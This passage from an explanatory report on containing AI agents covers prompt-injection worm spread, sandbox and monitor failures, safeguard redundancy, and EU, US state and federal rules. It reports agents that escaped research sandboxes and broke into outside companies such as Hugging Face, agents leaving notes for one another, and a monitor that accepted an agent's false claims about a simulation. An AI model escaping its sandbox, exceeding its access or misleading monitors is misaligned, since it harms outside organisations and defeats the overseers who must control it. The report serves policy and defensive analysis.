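where n is the number of agents that receive the text and p is the chance that each one follows it. Suppose an agent can write to 200 others. If p is 0.1%, R is 0.2 and the worm soon dies out. If p is 5%, R is 10 and it spreads quickly. These are roughly the success rates that Anthropic reported for one prompt injection attempt and for a hundred adapted attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, so a worm that could adapt would be much more dangerous than a fixed one.

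Containment can reduce n even if the model doesn't improve. If an agent may write to only ten others, R is 0.5 even when p is 5%. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also recommends reducing authority each time one agent delegates to another. That would limit the damage an affected agent could do, but it wouldn't stop the text from spreading.

### Is better sandboxing enough?

Anthropic's engineers are confident in containment because agents, like older software, "read files, open sockets, and spawn processes" (a socket is one end of a network connection). The operating system or a proxy can refuse each of these actions. Even a more capable model can't send a file out of a sandbox unless somebody has permitted a route or the software has a flaw.

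Some security specialists therefore saw OpenAI's July incident as a failure of ordinary security work. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought an openly available model from 2025 could have done much the same with suitable software around it. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes another specialist, Keirstead, who thought people or agents outside the sandbox should have fetched any software packages and put them in a read-only folder. Keirstead added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

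Researchers who spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident were less confident than the specialists that better security controls would be enough. Green gives evidence for both sides. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after it crashed in July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks, which supports the specialists' view. But the agents had first reached the internet through flaws that nobody had known about, so installing every available update would not have stopped them.

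Keirstead's design would have worked better because it removes the live service, along with any flaws in it. It suits a test in which the agent needs a fixed set of packages, but is much less suitable for the wholesaler's agent, which has to exchange messages with a bank. The kind of worm Green describes would also get past better sandboxes, because it would travel through messages that agents are allowed to send. There is therefore most reason to be confident in containment for agents with few connections, and less for agents that exchange messages with many people.

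Defenders can also use capable models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A repair stops every attacker from using that flaw, including agents not yet trained, but it protects only the organisations that install it. An attacker needs only one remaining flaw, and even a leading developer can fall behind on repairs, as OpenAI did when it failed to install one.

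### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, even with a perfect definition of harm and a perfectly reliable way to stop the machine. Their argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

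Running the program doesn't settle whether it will ever stop, because a program still running after a year might finish tomorrow or never. Even tiny programs can run for a long time before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a simple imaginary computer with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps.

The proof shows that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

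1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out a short harmful action.
3. T runs in isolation, so it harms nobody itself. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T finishes, and only then.
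4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. No procedure can reveal that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, an agent might write a script for the wholesaler that searches for a whole number with some rare property and pays a stranger €2 million if it finds one. To predict whether the script will do harm, a checker would have to know whether such a number exists, which may be an unsolved problem in mathematics.

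Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could carry out at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, no procedure can always determine whether the superintelligence will do harm. Containment is therefore impossible by their definition, which requires a control to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise.

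The proof is sound, but the definition is much stricter than the wholesaler needs, because it rules out any control that sometimes blocks a harmless action. The bank's limit of €10,000 a day blocks the script's payment without anyone having to predict what the script will do. It would also block a genuine bill for €12,000, so it doesn't count as containment under the paper's definition. But it prevents the €2 million loss, and the wholesaler can ask the bank to make an exception for that bill.

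The proof itself relies on a kind of containment in its third step, where T is harmless because it has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can take the harmful action after T finishes. If a boundary blocks that action, HaltHarm is harmless whether or not T finishes.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. They object that it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a superintelligence would be too complex. That is a good objection to verifying the agent, but the program that enforces the boundary can be far simpler. A check that compares a payment with a €10,000 limit is short enough to verify, however complex the agent that requested the payment.

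No rule can perfectly separate harmful actions from harmless ones within the limit, so small frauds may still get through. Real isolation software is also much longer than a payment check, so it contains flaws that a capable agent might find. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a new class of hypervisor built specifically to isolate hostile AI. Anthropic's engineers trust mature software because it has been through years of attacks, and a new hypervisor would at first lack that history.

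*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the hypothesis that people can build reliable, though not necessarily perfect, safeguards even against a superintelligence, because physical and engineering limits apply to it too. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people safely use billions of programs without a formal guarantee, but doubt that this experience would carry over to a superintelligence. Their proof cannot settle that doubt, because it shows only that errors must exist, not how often they would occur.

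### How much do several safeguards help?

If no single safeguard is perfect, developers can use several, but the benefit depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose someone has sent the wholesaler a forged invoice. The model, an automatic reviewer and a rule in the harness each have a 10% chance of missing the fraud. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is

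0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now add a 2% chance that one cause defeats all three. For example, they may all compare the invoice with the same supplier record, which somebody has already falsified. The total becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

The shared cause makes a complete failure about 21 times as likely. It also changes which improvement is worth paying for, as these figures show:

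| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards with unrelated mistakes | 0.1% |
| The same three, with a 2% shared cause | 2.1% |
| A fourth 10% safeguard that the shared cause also defeats | 2.01% |
| The three, with the shared cause reduced to 1% | 1.1% |
| A fourth 10% safeguard that the shared cause doesn't affect | 0.21% |

A second automatic reviewer that reads the same false record would therefore add almost no protection. The bank's own list of permitted accounts would help far more, as long as nobody can change it by editing the wholesaler's records.

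Safeguards have also failed for shared reasons in real tests. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the automatic reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands the reviewer missed. They refused only six, perhaps because a command that looks harmless to a model often looks harmless to a person too. Similarly, the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claims about a simulation made the same mistake as the agent.

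The figures in the table are for a single attempt, and a persistent agent can make many. Even with three unrelated safeguards, an agent that makes 1,000 separate attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm that stops the agent for good. The chance that it ever gets through is then

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

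An alarm that misses half the attempts can be very valuable if somebody acts on it. OpenAI staff saw an alert in June but let the test continue, so the agents could try again.

### What stricter containment costs

Tighter limits usually make products less useful. The wholesaler's first agent, for example, could only draft payments. Anthropic's engineers write that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, companies give up more by not using them. So improvements in capability make containment harder and also give companies stronger reasons to loosen it.

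Strict limits can also make safety tests less realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a test without internet access may make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Stored copies of web pages solve part of the problem, but an agent cannot use them to open an account or persuade a stranger. A model may also find it easier to recognise a sealed environment as a test. If so, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Testers could run sealed tests first, then open selected connections only under live monitoring, but this would take longer and cost more.

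The most drastic form of containment is to keep a model away from most users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it judged that the model could do too much damage for a general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access only to security researchers, a restriction Willison thought sounded necessary. Mythos was still unreleased in late July, when Green wrote about its work on cryptography.

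Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, which gave defenders time to use it on their own systems. The company expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defenders repair critical systems and safeguards improve. This plan is reasonable if defenders make the repairs before other developers release comparable models, but Anthropic can't control when those developers release them. The restriction also did not contain the model during Anthropic's own tests, and in one test a later version, Mythos 5, attacked outside systems.

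OpenAI has delayed its research instead, pausing some of its training in August after the Hugging Face incident. In September, Green reports, it paused further reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot. It is unclear whether either pause has ended. OpenAI's public models continued to advance, and Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that does not show whether training of the internal model resumed.

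The September pause came about two months after OpenAI began cutting its research sandboxes off from outside networks, so the new barriers still left a gap. But OpenAI noticed the agent and stopped further runs, which it had failed to do after the warnings in May and June. The pause is clearer evidence that OpenAI's response has improved than that its sandbox isolation has.

METR's doubling time gives a rough idea of what a pause costs in competition. If a company stands still for one month while a rival continues at the measured pace, the rival gains a horizon about 21% longer:

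2^(1 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.21

After three months, the difference is 78%. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a company that pauses one training run can continue its other research, and customers care about more than the length of task a model can finish. Even so, the figures help explain why a developer might choose a short pause over a thorough rebuild of its test environment.

A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, whose agents remain as dangerous as before. It would fall behind less if its competitors had to meet the same standard, but no developer can impose one on the others.

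## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws can hold competing developers to the same standard, and several now apply to companies that build or use AI agents. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop a model or an AI system and put it on the market, and for deployers, which use one in their work. Anthropic and OpenAI are providers, and the wholesaler is a deployer. California, New York and Illinois regulate only developers of the most capable models. Government agencies have also published voluntary guidance on securing agents.

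None of these laws was written specifically for agents, and the AI Act doesn't define the term. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent usually contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system. One product can therefore involve two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the system around it.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

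The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The guide *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the annex's eight areas, which include critical infrastructure, employment and access to essential services.

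The EU AI Act's rules on record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity bear directly on containment. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and let providers and deployers monitor the system in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act doesn't prescribe a log format or fields. It also raises the problem of proving to a regulator, months later, that nobody has altered a log. Article 12 doesn't mention chained hashes or a second, independent record.

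Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum would be long enough to investigate the wholesaler's fraud, which came to light about two months after the false email, but not Anthropic's January break-in, which nobody noticed for about seven months.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules partly address Mitchell and colleagues' complaint that users rarely get the means to supervise an agent. But the Act doesn't require approval before an agent sends money or deletes data. It specifically requires confirmation only for systems that identify people from biometric data,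 where two people must confirm the identification.

The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers. But awareness is a weak safeguard. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most hidden defects despite a warning about their automatic checks.

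The cybersecurity rule, *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. It lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, which describes prompt injection fairly well. Memory poisoning fits the list less well, because the Act uses "data poisoning" for attacks on training data, and the false bank number corrupted only the agent's notes. Another clause covers systems that continue to learn after sale, but it concerns biased outputs that influence later inputs. An agent that copies a false number from one note to the next does something similar, although its model has learned nothing. The general duty to resist attack probably covers such an agent, but no clause sets out what a provider must do about the agent's memory.

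### What the postponement means for agents

These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons lawmakers gave were delays in producing the technical standards that would help companies comply and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance.

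Sixteen months is a long time in this field. If the task lengths that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold over the first of these delays:

2^(16 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 22

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A significant change is hard to define for an agent, because developers keep rewriting the harness and the agent's own notes can alter its behaviour without a new software version.

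*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The paper advises providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is also useful for agents outside the high-risk class, because providers need to know what an agent can reach before they can apply least privilege.

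### When does a general-purpose agent become high-risk?

The EU AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, but vendors often sell one agent for almost any office task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose of an agent presented as broadly useful would include high-risk uses unless the vendor consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. For example, if a vendor's terms ban using the agent to sort job applications but an advertisement shows it doing so, the system would probably be high-risk.

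Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft extends this principle to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for components that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work.

The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026.

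### The EU's duties on the most capable models

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the postponement did not change the Act's duties on general-purpose models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to an FAQ from the European Commission (2025).

The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever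 is higher.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. The code requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

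The code's security measures mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft. They also cover the risk that a model will copy its own weights out, and they mention sandboxes as a protection. This is the closest that EU rules come to requiring developers to contain their models. But OpenAI's agents took another company's code and data rather than their own weights. The code's categories of cyberattack and loss of control are broad enough to cover that behaviour, though developers can choose how to isolate their agents.

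Article 55 also applies to models on the EU market. It is less clear how far it applies to a research model that a company never plans to release, such as one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include finished agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data. These powers are useful only where the Act sets a duty to enforce, and the duties for high-risk systems will not apply to most coding agents.

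### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a common template. They apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put the most duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on computing, but legislators replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

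The table compares the laws as they stood in December 2026. The California deadlines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
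|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk |
| Internal use of models | Safety framework must cover it, with regular summaries to the state | Safety framework must cover it, and incident reports must mention it | Follows the same template |
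| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A large developer's main duty is to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes the framework itself, it could break the law by ignoring its own rules on sandboxes, but probably not by publishing weak rules and following them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights.

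Internal use matters because the worst failures of 2026 happened during developers' own research and testing. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *The RAISE Act*, confirm that New York frameworks must address catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also requires each incident report to state whether internal use was involved, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. These provisions cover unreleased research models more clearly than the EU's do.

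However, the laws are designed for disasters. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Developers may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's reporting rule would have covered it only if it met another test, such as the one for deception.

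Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped much in the 2026 cases. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that one has occurred. In Irregular's tests, the evidence sat in logs for months before anyone looked at it. A duty to monitor live tests would have shortened that delay far more than a duty to report quickly.

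The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models would be at least €15 million for the same developer.

New York's requirements may eventually become more specific. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety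 Law*. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

The most detailed official document on containing agents is not a law. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the dangers into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or somebody steals its identity.
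- Design and configuration risks come from unsafe set-up, such as a system that checks permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks include an agent that turns off security updates because its goal is to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks arise when a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others connected to it.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an error.

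On privilege, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job ends. They also say that an agent should never be able to change its own privileges, and that the system should check permissions again at every request. In one of their examples, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-service agent. Because the agent keeps using permissions the system approved earlier, the attacker can reach account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

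The guidance advises operators to put high-risk agents in separate environments and control what passes between them. It doesn't help operators choose between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine, which differ greatly in how strongly they isolate an agent.

The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They recommend approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and outgoing network connections. Approving every outgoing connection would be unworkable for the wholesaler, whose agent contacts the bank for each payment. Approving a destination once and adding it to an allowlist would make better use of the clerk's attention. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but this adds little if the agents miss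 the same problems.

The agencies advise organisations to adopt agents gradually, starting with limited access, expanding it as experience grows and reducing it again after failures. The invoice agent's first year, when it could only draft payments, was consistent with this advice, but its second year was not. The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and the work of an agent with access to €2 million and four hundred suppliers' bank details is both risky and sensitive. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations already use them for more than the agencies recommend.

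Memory gets the least attention. The guidance covers monitoring how an agent uses memory, and it suggests that agents weigh how much to trust each data source. Motwani's experiment showed the weakness of leaving that judgement to the model, since some models still acted on planted entries that were labelled with their origin.

### NIST's agent standards

In early 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the initiative's aim as industry-led standards and open protocols that let agents work together securely. Pillsbury expected work on security controls, identity and permissions, communication between different vendors' agents, and testing.

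In its early publications under this programme, NIST mostly asked questions and set no requirements. Its request for information, open until 9 March, covered threats specific to agents, human supervision, secure development, logging and incident response. NIST also planned listening sessions in April with people from finance, health care and education. Its separate paper on agent identity, which also sets no requirements, has since drawn hundreds of responses.

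They could still affect what companies do. Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often shape what supervisors expect and what terms large customers demand. For instance, a bank might refuse to let a business connect an agent to its accounts unless the agent met a future NIST standard. Such a requirement could affect the wholesaler sooner than a new law would.

### How the instruments compare

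| Instrument | Sandboxing | Permissions | Memory | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (binding from December 2027) | No specific rule | No specific rule | Covered at most by the general duty to resist attack | People must be able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Mentioned as a protection against a model copying itself out | Limits on access to model weights | No specific measure | No general rule for agents' actions | Serious incidents reported to the AI Office |
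| Three state laws (binding) | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the developer's framework | No specific rule | No specific rule | Incident reports only |
| Six-agency guidance (advice) | Separation of high-risk agents, with little on methods | Detailed advice | Monitoring and attention to sources | Before actions with a high impact | Detailed advice, with no write access for agents |
| NIST initiative (in preparation) | Comments invited on security controls | Paper on identity and permissions | No separate proposal | Comments invited on human supervision | Comments invited on logging |

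The binding rules include little on how to contain an agent, and the detailed guidance is voluntary. The AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The term does not refer to software isolation.

A good reason to keep laws general is that a statute requiring a particular kind of container would soon be out of date, as many fixes in the harness already are. The EU puts broad duties in the law and technical detail in standards, which experts can revise more easily. But those standards are late, and until they exist, providers have to guess what level of protection is enough.

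The clearest gap in these instruments is memory. None of them requires expiry dates for permissions, records of where an agent's notes came from, or a way to remove a false note and everything derived from it. Motwani's results suggest that a rule requiring records of origin would be worthwhile, because those records would also make false notes much easier to remove.

### Does any binding rule cover the invoice agent?

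The three state laws apply to the company that developed the agent's model, not to the wholesaler, which doesn't train models. But a fraud of €8,400 is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under those laws.

Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The nearest entries in Annex III concern essential services. In its examples under *Essential Services*, the European Commission limits the credit-scoring category to systems that assess individuals rather than companies, and excludes systems that assess only companies' claims for reimbursement from public bodies. The invoice agent checks bills against purchase orders, and most of its suppliers are companies.

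A small change in the agent's job could make it high-risk. Some suppliers are sole traders, who are natural persons, so an agent that scored their creditworthiness might be high-risk. An agent that rated the clerks' performance might be too, since Annex III covers the management of workers. If the wholesaler gave a general-purpose agent such a task against the vendor's instructions, it could take on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

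Under the draft guidelines, the agent could also count as a high-risk system if the vendor advertises it for every kind of office work, including hiring, even though the wholesaler uses it only for invoices. Read literally, the Act would then require the wholesaler to keep logs and assign a trained person to oversee the agent from December 2027.

The Act already requires every deployer, including the wholesaler, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendments softened this duty. Training the clerk to doubt the agent's description of a payment would be a sensible way to meet it. The GDPR also requires appropriate security for any personal data the agent handles.

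The binding rule that would help most against this fraud concerns payments, not AI. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. On 31 March, the bank would probably have found that the packaging firm's name didn't match the fraudster's account. The payer can proceed despite the warning, and a business can opt out of the check when it sends payments in batches. The wholesaler should therefore keep the check on and set the harness to hold any payment that triggers a warning until the clerk has phoned the supplier.

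## What power do governments have over how developers contain their models?

The laws in force leave most choices about containment to developers. When a developer chooses badly, a public body may have the power to obtain information, to test or inspect, to order a halt, and to punish. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a government with the power to obtain information might have learned in May that agents were leaving notes for one another. With the power to inspect, it could have examined the shared package service. The power to order a halt would have let it stop the tests on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff allowed them to continue, and the power to punish would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to stop them itself.

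### Testing by agreement

The main civilian tester in the United States is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI staff to evaluate models before and after release.

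CAISI therefore has some of the first two powers, but only while a company agrees to cooperate. It can't order a halt or impose a fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer. The center has also had an unsettled year, with one director pushed out after four days, according to Axios.

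These evaluations mainly measure what a model can do. Officials can infer from a high score at breaking into computers that a model needs a strong sandbox, but they would have to examine the developer's sandbox separately to know whether it is strong.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role on 2 June 2026 through an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how skilled AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of the decision.

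The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That could deter criminals, but it is poorly suited to dealing with careless developers, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended its agents to break into the systems of the companies they attacked.

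The administration presented the finished framework to leading developers at the White House on 4 August and does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework's contents using reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights private), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a group of officials from different agencies reviews them.

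The framework appears not to cover models that anyone can download, including Chinese models close to the American frontier. The Congressional Research Service warns of similar gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

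### Eighteen days of export controls

The US administration forced two models off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a directive, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

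The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge it.

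The government relaxed the ban in stages. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. According to GovConWire, Anthropic also promised the government wider access to models before release, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

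The Commerce Department thus used its power to halt as a way to get powers over information and testing. It can also punish violations, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful ones under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

But export controls are badly suited to containment, because they restrict who may use a model, not what it may reach. During those 18 days, an American engineer at Anthropic could still have run Mythos 5 in a faulty sandbox. The controls also affected people who had no part in the dispute. If the wholesaler's agent had depended on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday evening. At twenty invoices per working day, about 240 would have gone unprocessed before service resumed, unless the wholesaler had switched to a model that was still available.

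### The White House accord

After the summer's break-ins, the administration asked developers for promises instead of issuing more orders. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list under SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, though it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

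Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

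One clause of the pact directly concerns containment. Companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The clause describes the right result but sets no standard for sandboxes, network access or credentials. A company that signed in good faith could still leave a connection open, as Anthropic's testing partner did.

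The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that followed. The table's last column shows what each commitment would have to specify before an outsider could check it properly.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a training run or test |
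| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may inspect, and when the work must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Which controls, and for which models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | What happens if the meeting doesn't take place |

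A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, since no date has been set for the audit itself. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing any of the deadlines. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding" but thought the meeting gave it more weight.

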